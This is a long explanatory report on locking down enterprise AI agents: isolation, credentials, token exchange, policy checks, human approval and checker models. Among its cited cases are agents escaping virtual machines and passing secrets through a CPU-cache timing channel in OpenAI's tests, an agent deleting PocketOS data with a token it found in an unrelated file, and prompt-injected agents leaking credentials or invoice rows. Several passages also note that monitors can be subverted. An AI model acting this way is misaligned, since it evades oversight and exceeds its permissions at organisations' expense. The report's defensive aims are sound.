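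OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October with no live internet access, and reports long delays to its research as a result. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* cites former researcher Steven Adler, who says that fully isolating the servers would practically require research teams to move into the data centres. OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models work with stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI doesn't consider the live internet necessary for training or for most evaluation. An office agent that answers support cases needs live access even less, so blocking the internet by default should disrupt an ordinary company much less.

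OpenAI also tested the new isolation with teams of its own agents. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* also reports that agents on separate virtual machines, with no network connection between them, exchanged test secrets by timing a processor's memory. METR and Redwood Research found several more new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Although these findings come from some of the most capable agents in existence, working specifically to escape, they are a good reason to keep sandboxes and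 domain controllers on separate hosts.

### OpenShell, Agyn and ordinary firewalls

At the end of September 2026, Nvidia announced OpenShell, an open-source runtime (the software layer in which an agent operates) designed to keep agents away from systems and data they aren't authorised to use. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down "rogue" AI agents?*, Nvidia's Ali Golshan says the aim is to "draw a deterministic line" that an agent can't reason its way across. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, thinks the work is needed but expects it to take organisations much more effort than a one-click installation. Neither man offers test results, so the case for OpenShell so far rests on its design.

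Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents. It controls each agent's network access separately. When a message arrives, the platform starts a new instance of an agent and gives it its own certificate. An overlay network, which runs on top of the ordinary one, checks the certificate before any application code runs, and the agent can reach only the services its policy names. By default, the platform stops the instance and deletes its network identity after five idle minutes. Passwords and keys go only into the containers that need them, usually those running tools.

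This allows finer control than a firewall rule for a whole zone. Two support agents in the same zone could have access to different brokers, and an old instance's certificate would soon stop working. But Benkovich and Valkov, who built Agyn, haven't measured its security. Their evaluation is a table of seven features, and it doesn't record any attack on Agyn. Agyn has all seven and four competing platforms lack some, though some of the competitors' entries mean only that support is partial or unknown.

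Organisations can use existing controls while these products mature. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says network segmentation and firewall rules can make a sandbox, provided someone checks for open ports and back doors. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix lets his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), writing for a group of more than 100 contributors, say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

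### Misuse of a permitted connection

A firewall can't detect misuse of a connection it permits. If a hijacked support agent asks the broker for a customer's record, the packets look the same as those of a legitimate request. An agent that deploys software to Railway needs Railway on its list of approved sites, so a proxy would have let through the request that deleted PocketOS's data. The zones also wouldn't have helped against the ARTEX attackers, who signed in to cloud directories from outside with stolen application credentials.

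GitLab (2026) gives the usual reply that organisations need to tighten their lists of permitted connections, citing OpenAI's observation that agents can affect only what their privileges and connections let them reach. This is sound, but an agent that takes over a system also gains that system's connections. In the flow table, an agent that takes over a broker can reach the broker's data store and applications. If it then takes over an application that uses the directory, it can contact a domain controller. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from exposed user credentials to administrator-level access to one cluster between 10 and 13 July, so a chain of this length may delay a capable agent for only a few days.

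The design can still limit what an agent gains from each takeover. If one broker serves five data stores, an agent that takes it over can access all five. Giving each store its own broker, with a credential for only that store, reduces this to one. Separate brokers cost more to run and do not prevent misuse within the store the agent reaches.

For each permitted row, an organisation should therefore ask what the worst possible request over that connection would do. If the result would be unacceptable, it can remove the row or route the connection through a broker that allows fewer requests.

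## Giving agents credentials that cannot open protected systems

A firewall can control whether a helpdesk agent connects to the ticket system, but not which tickets the agent may read or change. Those permissions depend on the credential the agent presents and whose rights it carries.

### A user's session, the agent's account, or a token naming both

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's session or account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes this credential sharing as common. The agent gets all of the user's access, and the logs show only the user's name, so nobody can tell later whether the user or the agent deleted a file.

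If an agent has its own account, the logs record its actions under its own name. Microsoft recommends giving each such account a named owner and a written purpose. But a separate account can make the agent a confused deputy, meaning that people with fewer permissions can use it to do things their own accounts don't allow, like the insider who had a patching agent delete the firewall logs.

A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent, so a system can require both to have permission before allowing an action. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only Alice's calendar. An agent that runs overnight with nobody signed in has to use its own account instead, which should have fewer permissions because no user's rights limit it.

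Teams often don't decide which arrangement an agent will use. Microsoft warns that they discover this during an incident, when the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised it.

### The rule for effective access

An agent should be able to use a permission only if the organisation has granted it to the agent, the user has it too, and the task needs it. Even then, the agent should not get a permission that opens a protected system. If G, U and T are the sets of permissions that the agent, the user and the task have or need, and P is the set that opens protected systems, the agent's effective access is:

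E = (G ∩ U ∩ T) − P

Suppose a company has 40 permissions, 6 of which open protected systems. Its helpdesk agent has 12 permissions. One of them, resetting staff passwords, is among those 6, and someone granted it by mistake. A clerk has 15 permissions, including 9 that the agent also has. A domain administrator has all 40.

Each of them asks the agent to help a colleague who can't get into the expenses application. The task needs four permissions: reading the ticket, reading the application's error log, replying to the ticket and resetting the colleague's password. The agent has all four, but the clerk has only the first three.

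| What limits the agent | Clerk starts it | Administrator starts it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's session | 15 | 40, including 6 protected |
| The agent's own account | 12, including 1 protected | 12, including 1 protected |
| Agent's grants and user's rights | 9 | 12, including 1 protected |
| The same, and the task's needs | 3 | 4, including 1 protected |
| The same, minus protected systems | 3 | 3 |

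An agent with its own account lets the clerk do things she has no right to do herself, such as resetting the payroll manager's password. Checking her rights as well as the agent's prevents this, but that check doesn't restrict the agent when the administrator starts it, because she has every right in the company. Limiting the agent to the task doesn't remove the password reset either, because the task requires it. Only the subtraction removes it, and the agent can still do the other three steps and leave the reset to a person.

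The organisation can block agents' access to protected systems in two places. The identity provider can refuse to issue any agent a token for a protected system, and the protected system can reject any token that identifies an agent. Neither check works if the agent uses an administrator's own session, because nothing in that session shows that an agent is using it. Administrators should therefore start agents only from an ordinary account, on a machine where they never sign in as administrators.

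### Token exchange, step by step

The identity provider can apply much of this rule when it exchanges a user's token for a narrower one. For the clerk's request, the exchange works like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the helpdesk application, which receives a token that identifies her.
2. The application sends the task and the token to the software around the agent. The model sees only the task.
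3. That software proves which agent it is running. In Microsoft's Entra, as Compass Security explains, it uses the credential of the agent's blueprint to obtain an exchange token for that one agent.
4. It presents both tokens to the identity provider and asks for a third, valid only for the ticket system.
5. The identity provider checks the agent's grants, the clerk's rights and the list of protected systems. If the request passes, it issues a short-lived token that names the clerk and the agent and lists the permissions.
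6. The ticket system checks the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time, then applies its own rules about what the clerk may do.

An identity provider usually has no information about the task, so the software in step 4 has to request only the permissions the task needs. The model should not influence which permissions the software requests.

An attacker who steals the final token can use it on one service until it expires, which took ten minutes in one of Compass Security's tests. NIST says a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can reduce this risk further by tying the token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. The clerk's original token is more valuable, because an agent that obtains it may be able to exchange it for access to other services. The software that performs the exchange should therefore run where the agent's own commands can't reach it.

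### Where the standards stand

OAuth, the usual standard for issuing these tokens, has had a method of token exchange since 2020, but how to use it for agents is less settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper, proposed a project on this at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later work, so the project won't initially cover attackers' agents.

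The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A post published on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), set out ten principles for agents. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent needs an identity traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter.

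NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. By mid-November, NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was still inviting more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) NCCoE has yet to publish the practice guide, which will include worked examples built from commercial products.

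The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting some of the missing parts. NIST mentions three of its drafts:

- Transaction Tokens carry details of the original request along a chain of people, agents and services, so that each link can pass on less authority than it received.
- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) covers how programs identify themselves across different systems.
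- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) lets an application use a statement from the company's identity provider to get a token for another service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, already uses ID-JAG. Previously, each employee had to approve each connection. At a company with 500 engineers and 12 connections each, that would mean 6,000 consent screens, none of them visible to the IT department (AI Beat, 2026). Under an MCP extension that became stable on 18 June 2026, the agent's software gets a signed assertion when the user signs in to their company account. The software then exchanges the assertion for an access token at the server that issues tokens for the tool.

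The company can now decide in one place which tools agents are allowed to connect to, and leave every protected system off the list. But the extension doesn't check each call an agent makes after connecting, so a hijacked agent can still misuse a tool on the list.

The main protocol has become stricter too. Since mid-2025, it has required tokens that work only for one named server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. The revision of 28 July 2026 also requires the agent's software to check which issuer sent a response. The Agentic AI Foundation says this prevents mix-up attacks, in which an attacker's server tricks the software into sending it a credential meant for another server. A server is still vulnerable if its developers ignore these rules.

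### A broker that adds the secret after the model has finished

Many older systems accept only a password or a fixed key. Tests by Okta suggest that giving either one to the agent is risky even if nobody hijacks the agent. Okta sells identity management, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to SC Media, Okta's researchers spent several months attacking agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with several models.

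The researchers asked one agent only to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it typed all its stored credentials, including passwords and a GitHub token, into a visible field. In another test, they simulated taking over the Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to send them a token in the chat, but they got it to post a screenshot that showed the token. A third agent handed over a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens, and only then warned that someone should revoke it. SC Media gives no counts, so these results don't show how often agents leak credentials in these ways.

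A filter that searches an agent's messages for keys could easily miss the one in the screenshot. It is safer to have a broker add the key after the model has written its request:

1. The model asks to add a reply to ticket 4182. Its request contains no key.
2. The software around the model sends the request to the broker, with a short-lived credential that identifies the agent.
3. The broker checks the request against fixed rules.
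4. The broker takes the ticket system's key from the secrets vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to the one address that an administrator has approved for that key.
5. The broker removes any credentials from the response and passes the rest to the model.

The fixed address stops an attacker from making the agent send the request, and the key with it, to the attacker's server. Step 5 is necessary because some services repeat the original request in their error messages.

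Agyn, the platform built by Benkovich and Valkov, also keeps tools' keys away from the model. Each tool server has its own files and processes, so a flaw in one doesn't expose another's keys. But Agyn keeps an agent's workspace between sessions, so a key the agent saved there would remain in the next session.

### What Entra Agent ID refuses to agents

Microsoft builds some limits on agents' privileges into its directory. Agents cannot hold the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role, according to Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026. They also can't hold any role that a customer has defined, or join a group that can receive directory roles. Microsoft blocks permissions that would let an agent manage every application or every user account, and administrators can't override the block.

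The same documentation lists more than 80 roles that agents may hold. Many are harmless, such as Printer Technician, but an organisation should withhold several others:

| Role that agents may hold | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|
| Exchange Administrator | Manages the company's email, including mailboxes that receive password-reset links |
| SharePoint Administrator | Manages the sites where staff keep shared files |
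| Global Reader | Reads settings and data across the directory and Microsoft 365 |
| Windows 365 Administrator | Can manage security groups, which may give access to other systems |
| AI Administrator | Can add credentials to agents' blueprints |

Microsoft's "privileged" label is a poor guide to which roles are safe to give agents. Semperis, which sells directory security, tried to assign the 32 roles with that label to agent users, the optional second accounts that let agents use services such as Outlook and Teams. Entra allowed three: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. It also allowed Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which don't have the label but which Semperis considers Tier 0 in practice.

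Every blueprint change that Compass Security tested worked with the AI Administrator role, so an agent with that role could presumably sign in as any other agent in the organisation.

Agent users also need their own access policy. Microsoft explains that a policy covering agent identities doesn't apply to agent users, so an organisation that blocks only agent identities leaves agent users unblocked.

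### Working out what a task needs

The set T is the hardest part of the rule to fill in. If an agent does only a few kinds of job, administrators can write a short list of permissions for each. Microsoft suggests roles as small as "Create a draft ticket". But a general assistant receives requests nobody listed in advance, so another program has to work out the permissions from each request.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether a small language model could identify the permissions a request needs. The dataset contained 600 synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The agent received a permission only if both the model and a fixed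 list for the department allowed it. A third layer removed risky combinations, such as permission to both read a database and send web requests.

Noyan scored each of the 15 permissions from one to three points for severity, for a total of 31. The department lists alone removed 27.9% of the points held by an agent with every permission, leaving about 22 per task. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5. The rules on combinations removed no more points.

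These percentages can mislead because they count every removed permission, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In this test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable model should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

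If almost a quarter of tasks stall, staff will probably ask for broader permissions, as users of GitHub tokens already do. Noyan's results therefore support using such a model to record what it would have refused, but not yet using it to block tasks in an ordinary office.

The model reads the task before the agent starts, so malicious text that the agent reads later can't change the model's decision. An attacker can still influence that decision if someone pastes the attacker's email into the task, and Noyan expects the model to then grant too much access. All 600 requests in the test were legitimate, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. A vague request can also lead the model to grant too much access, even without an attacker. If a manager asks an agent to "sort out finance's problems", almost any permission in the finance department could seem relevant.

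Some of the errors came from the permissions themselves. A single permission covered reading any database, so no model could separate access to a product list, for example, from access to the payroll. That permission accounted for 34% of the severity-weighted excess.

### Keys in files, and access that nobody removed

The effective-access rule covers only the credentials that an organisation deliberately issues to its agents. None of these checks would have applied to the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file.

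GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, tested how readily an agent finds them. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, the company's researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old versions or on side branches. They then gave the repository to the agent, a version of ARTEX that had no special tool for finding secrets.

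In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. One of the keys it recovered had appeared in only one version of the code before being deleted. The model refused to use what it found, so the test measures discovery rather than theft, but attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

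Deleting a key from a file is therefore not enough. Someone also has to cancel it, and organisations often don't. GitGuardian rechecked secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Access that an organisation granted deliberately can also outlast its purpose. Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of agents at its customers over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Some of the agents idle for 60 days may do quarterly work, but that is less likely to explain 180 days without a run. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending an unsigned web request. Of all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys in their configuration.

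In a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* gives no sample size. Neither vendor studied a random sample of companies, so their percentages may not hold elsewhere. But both describe a fault that any organisation can look for in its own systems.

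An expiry date on every grant would prevent much of this. Microsoft advises keeping an agent's account stable and putting the time limit on its extra permissions. In Entra, permissions granted directly to an agent have no expiry date. Semperis describes access packages as an alternative. They grant a bundle of permissions for a limited time and require someone to request an extension. Disabling an unused agent is only a partial remedy. Microsoft warns that the agent's permissions remain in the directory and take effect again if anyone re-enables it.

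### Inherited rights and agents that create accounts

Some organisations in Delinea's survey reported limiting an agent only by the permissions of the employee who launches it. But employees can accumulate rights as they change jobs over the years. In the worked example, this policy gives the administrator's agent all 40 permissions.

Entra has another kind of inheritance, in which an administrator approves permissions once on a blueprint and all its agents receive them. Compass Security found that these permissions don't appear when someone inspects the agent itself. Semperis adds that the standard version of Microsoft's programming interface leaves them out, while the test version includes them. An audit tool that uses the standard version may therefore report that an agent has no dangerous permissions when it does.

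Blueprints can also create agent identities. In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint's own account in the directory always had permission to do this, even when the administration portal didn't show the permission. A hijacked agent that finds the blueprint's credential on its machine can therefore sign in as existing agents and create new ones, which will still work after staff disable the original agent.

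Permission to assign roles is worse. In a test, Compass Security took over the account of a blueprint's owner and added a credential to the blueprint. It then signed in as an agent allowed to assign directory roles and made the owner's account a Global Administrator. Microsoft's rules would have prevented the agent from holding that role itself, but not from giving it to someone else.

An organisation can close most of these routes with a few settings. It can keep the blueprint's credential in a separate service that performs the token exchange, where neither the model nor its tools can read the credential. It can also let agents inherit only named permissions, and use separate blueprints for agents with different levels of access. No agent should be able to create accounts, add credentials, assign roles or approve permissions, including for other agents. P should include these four powers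 even when the task seems to need them.

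## Deciding each sensitive request outside the model

A credential limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it can't show whether a particular request makes sense. For example, an HR agent might be allowed to change employees' bank details through a broker in front of the payroll system. Its permission is the same whether an employee has really changed banks or a criminal has emailed HR in her name. The model can't be relied on to decide, because the criminal's email is part of its input and could influence its answer. A policy decision point outside the model should decide instead, using fixed rules.

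### One request and four outcomes

1. An email from an employee opens case 7731, and a clerk gives the case to the agent.
2. The agent asks the broker to put a new account number on the payroll record linked to the case.
3. The broker pauses the request and sends the policy decision point six facts: which agent is asking, for which person, for which task, what operation it wants, on which record, and how many records the request covers.
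4. The policy decision point compares these facts with its rules and with the current state of the case, and returns an outcome.
5. The broker carries out the outcome and logs it.

The first three facts come from the agent's certificate, the clerk's token and the case system. If the model could supply them, a hijacked agent could claim to be working for the payroll manager.

The rule itself can be short:

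```
decide(agent, user, task, operation, object, amount):
    if any fact is missing or unverified:          REFUSE
    if operation on object is barred to agents:    REFUSE
    if agent, user or task lacks the permission:   REFUSE
    if amount exceeds the task's limit:
        if operation changes data:                 REFUSE
        otherwise cut amount to the limit
    if operation is on the approval list:          HOLD FOR A PERSON
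    if amount is now smaller than requested:       ALLOW IN REDUCED FORM
    otherwise:                                     ALLOW

if decide() crashes or takes too long:             REFUSE
```

| The HR agent asks to | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Read the employee's job title | Allow |
| Read ten years of her payslips to answer a question about last month | Allow in reduced form, with last month's payslip only |
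| Change her bank account | Hold for a person |
| Change 50 employees' bank accounts for one case | Refuse |
| Add her to an administrators' group | Refuse |

The reduced form applies only to reads. The rule refuses oversized changes outright because a partial change can leave records in a worse state than no change.

### Checking every request, and failing closed

An agent's situation can change between requests. The case may close, the clerk may move to another department, or the agent may read a malicious email. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends a central policy decision point that verifies identity and permission for each request. In its example of the support-ticket agent, the attacker took advantage of an "allow" decision made at start-up.

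Fixed rules are fast enough for this. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions in a system at Microsoft took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and that 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds. At the average speed, 400 requests a day would add about 1.3 seconds. Policies that consider the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each argument are slower. Surapani and colleagues estimate that they take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which becomes noticeable in a job with hundreds of tool calls.

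The check must also fail closed, meaning that the broker refuses the request if it gets no answer. If the broker let requests through during an outage, an attacker could get them through by causing one, for example by flooding the policy decision point with complicated requests. Failing closed also means that the agents' sensitive work stops whenever the policy decision point does, so an organisation that relies on the agents should run more than one copy of the policy decision point.

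As with the firewall, the rules and the machine that runs them need the same protection as the systems they guard, and no agent should be able to change either.

### Six places to put the check

Surapani and colleagues' September 2026 survey compares six places where software can intercept an agent's request:

| Place | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
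| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and any sub-agents | Tied to one agent framework |
| Around each tool | The tool and its arguments | Misses hidden side effects |
| At a gateway or tool server | Target, operation and token | May lack the task and the origin of the request |
| At the edge of the sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | Can't judge business actions such as a payment |
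| In the target system | Resource and operation | Often has only the credential holder's name |

In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking it to email salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary from the HR system and then send the email. A check in the software that runs the assistant can refuse both requests without recognising the line as an attack, because the task covers only reading the calendar and the instruction came from an untrusted invitation.

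A gateway in front of the email service has less information. It receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so without more context it must either block all outside email or let this message through. But it does stop a sub-agent that bypasses the first check. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend checking requests in several places.

For protected systems, the check at the broker or in the target system matters most, because an attacker's agent doesn't run inside the organisation's software and so avoids any checks there. The software that runs the organisation's own agents can still help by sending the broker a signed record of each agent's task and any untrusted text the agent has read.

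The survey also rates three ways of setting up agents. It finds substantial checking of each request in MCP with OAuth and in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, but no shared enforcement when agents from two organisations work together. Amazon's access rules apply to every call in Bedrock, but an agent that calls another agent uses its own role's permissions and can't pass on only some of them. Surapani and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to requests carrying the credential but not the task. They based their ratings on specifications and official documentation and did not test running systems.

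### What the approver has to see

Requiring a person to approve an agent's request is a reliable safeguard only if that person gets enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

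The agent's own summary won't reveal the problem, because a hijacked agent can describe the file as "the totals you asked for", and an agent that has made an honest mistake may do the same. Hossain and colleagues instead take the evidence from a separate recorder, which logs the calls the agent made and the sources of each file it built.

They tested four displays on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one display for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

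| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help, but the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in favor of rearranging, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests overall, in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. People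 would have less reason to stay alert in an office where perhaps one request in a thousand is unsafe.

When deciding whether to approve the change of bank account, the clerk's manager should see the employee's name, the old and new account numbers, the sender's address and the case that prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues would add choices beyond yes and no, such as approving once or narrowing the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the action is reversible. This change is reversible until payday, so the manager has time to phone the employee on the number already in the employee's file.

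### Executing exactly what the person approved

An approval doesn't control what gets executed if the agent can change the request afterwards. The broker should store the complete request before anyone reviews it, show the reviewer that stored copy, and then execute the same copy. If the agent changes any part of the request, the broker should treat the altered version as a new request.

Names and commands need extra care because they can stay the same while the contents behind them change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The broker can store a cryptographic hash of the file and refuse to continue if the hash no longer matches, since a mismatch means the file has changed. It should also repeat the policy check just before execution, because the case may have closed while the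 request was waiting.

Just-in-time access applies the same idea to credentials. After the manager approves the new bank account, the system issues a credential that works only for that change to that record and expires after five minutes. If this happens three times a day, the permission exists for 15 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 1%. An attacker who takes over the agent at any other time finds no credential for changing bank accounts. The attacker can still request one, so the approval step has to catch fraudulent requests.

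Withdrawing a permission doesn't withdraw what the agent learned while it had it. In the design that Parkinson and colleagues propose, called elastic least privilege, the system therefore remembers the kinds of access an agent has had since its session began. Each extra permission has a cost, drawn from a limited budget, and expires on its own. The cost rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of:

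s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination the session has already accumulated. If the forbidden combination is the three things in Meta's "rule of 2", one gives a factor of 1.5 and two give a factor of 3. At three the factor would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. Nobody has tested the design yet, and a model won't necessarily conserve its budget, but the refusal at three doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

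### When two people have to agree

Some changes, such as restoring a domain controller from backup or deleting a store of health records, are too dangerous for one person to approve. A second approver protects against a careless or dishonest colleague and against an attacker who has taken over one administrator's account. The two approvers need separate accounts, and neither should be the person who started the agent.

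The Australian Signals Directorate recommends requiring agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and also human approval when the stakes are high. But if the agents use the same model, the same text may mislead all of them, so their agreement can be little more reliable than one agent's decision.

A second human approval, like a second layer of network controls, adds protection only if it can fail independently of the first. Two reviewers who read the same misleading screen may both be fooled, so the second should check something different, for example by phoning whoever asked for the change while the first examines the request.

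The designers should decide in advance which requests need one approval and which need two. The directorate warns against leaving that to the agent, since a hijacked agent would exempt its own request from approval.

### How many requests a person can review

Suppose a company's agents make 400 sensitive requests a day and a proper review takes two minutes. Holding 5% of them for review means 20 reviews and 40 minutes of work, while holding 40% means 160 reviews and 5 hours 20 minutes, which is most of one reviewer's day. A reviewer with that many requests will speed up. At the 33 seconds per request that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the best display, the reviewer could finish all 160 in about an hour and a half, but the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests at that speed.

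Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

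Letting users set rules in advance might reduce the load. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* on 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

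The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the excessive actions went through under the rules, compared with roughly 40% under individual approval and 46% under model review. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of 140 to "ask". Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked.

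The participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, so trained security staff may do better. Both experiments were also much shorter than a working day, with Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasting about 20 minutes. Neither measured how many bad requests a reviewer catches after a hundred prompts.

The results still support settling as many requests as possible without human review. Security staff can decide in advance to allow small, reversible actions and to refuse anything no reviewer should ever approve, such as direct access to the directory. In the example, this could reduce the share of requests held for review from 40% to 5%.

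The system also needs a limit on repeated requests. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permissions, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. For example, the broker could suspend a task after three refusals and notify someone, so that the agent can't keep asking until the reviewer gives in.

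### Eight months at Microsoft

Malik and colleagues' system controls more than 20 agents that help run the networks in hundreds of Microsoft's data centres. It refuses each request by default and allows it only if it passes every check. The system checks the identities of the agent and the person it works for, then the person's group membership, the tool, the function, the values in the request and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open.

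Agents can read from core systems and network devices but can't write to them. When an agent flags a device for a change, it passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Temporary permission for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours, and agents can use it only through a playbook. Changes to production systems need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

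Over eight months, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised writes. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the 450 agent operations a day in their table of results, that is one or two wrong refusals daily. (Their abstract mentions thousands of daily operations, but that figure also covers playbooks.)

All the authors work for Microsoft, and they report no audit or attack by outsiders. The count of zero shows that a large organisation can run useful agents for months without giving them direct write access to its most critical systems, but it doesn't show that an attacker would fail. A bad change that the rules mistakenly permitted would presumably count as authorised, and the 47 attempts wouldn't include any that went undetected. Even if those 47 were typical of future attempts, zero successes would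 be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Agents can still write to some corporate and development systems, and if one of those feeds a deployment pipeline, it could be a control path to the core. A hijacked agent might also choose the wrong playbook or give the right one a harmful target, so the playbook's inputs need the same checks as any other request. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't fully handle agents that act on one another's output. They also found that the person an agent works for must be signed in, which is inconvenient when something breaks at night.

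### A second model as the checker

Unlike fixed rules, a second model can detect when a customer email contains someone else's diagnosis. It can also judge whether a request fits a loosely worded task. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they start.

But the second model is open to the same attacks as the first, so text that hijacks the agent may also work on the checker, especially if both use the same model. Parkinson and colleagues note that attackers can subvert such monitors. Surapani and colleagues also point out a circularity when the model that needs permission helps to write the policy that governs it.

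A recorder can catch some of the same problems without relying on a model's judgment. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's instruction. It found 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked those violations, along with anything it had too little evidence to judge, the share of test runs in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Because it missed 13 violations, it works better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement for them.

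A model checker can be useful if it can only make decisions stricter. It may turn "allow" into "hold" or "refuse", but never the reverse. An attacker who fully controls the checker gains nothing beyond what the fixed rules permit. The main drawback is false alarms. If the checker wrongly holds 2% of 400 requests a day, it adds eight daily reviews, which take 16 minutes of someone's time.

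## Whether agents should administer identity systems at all

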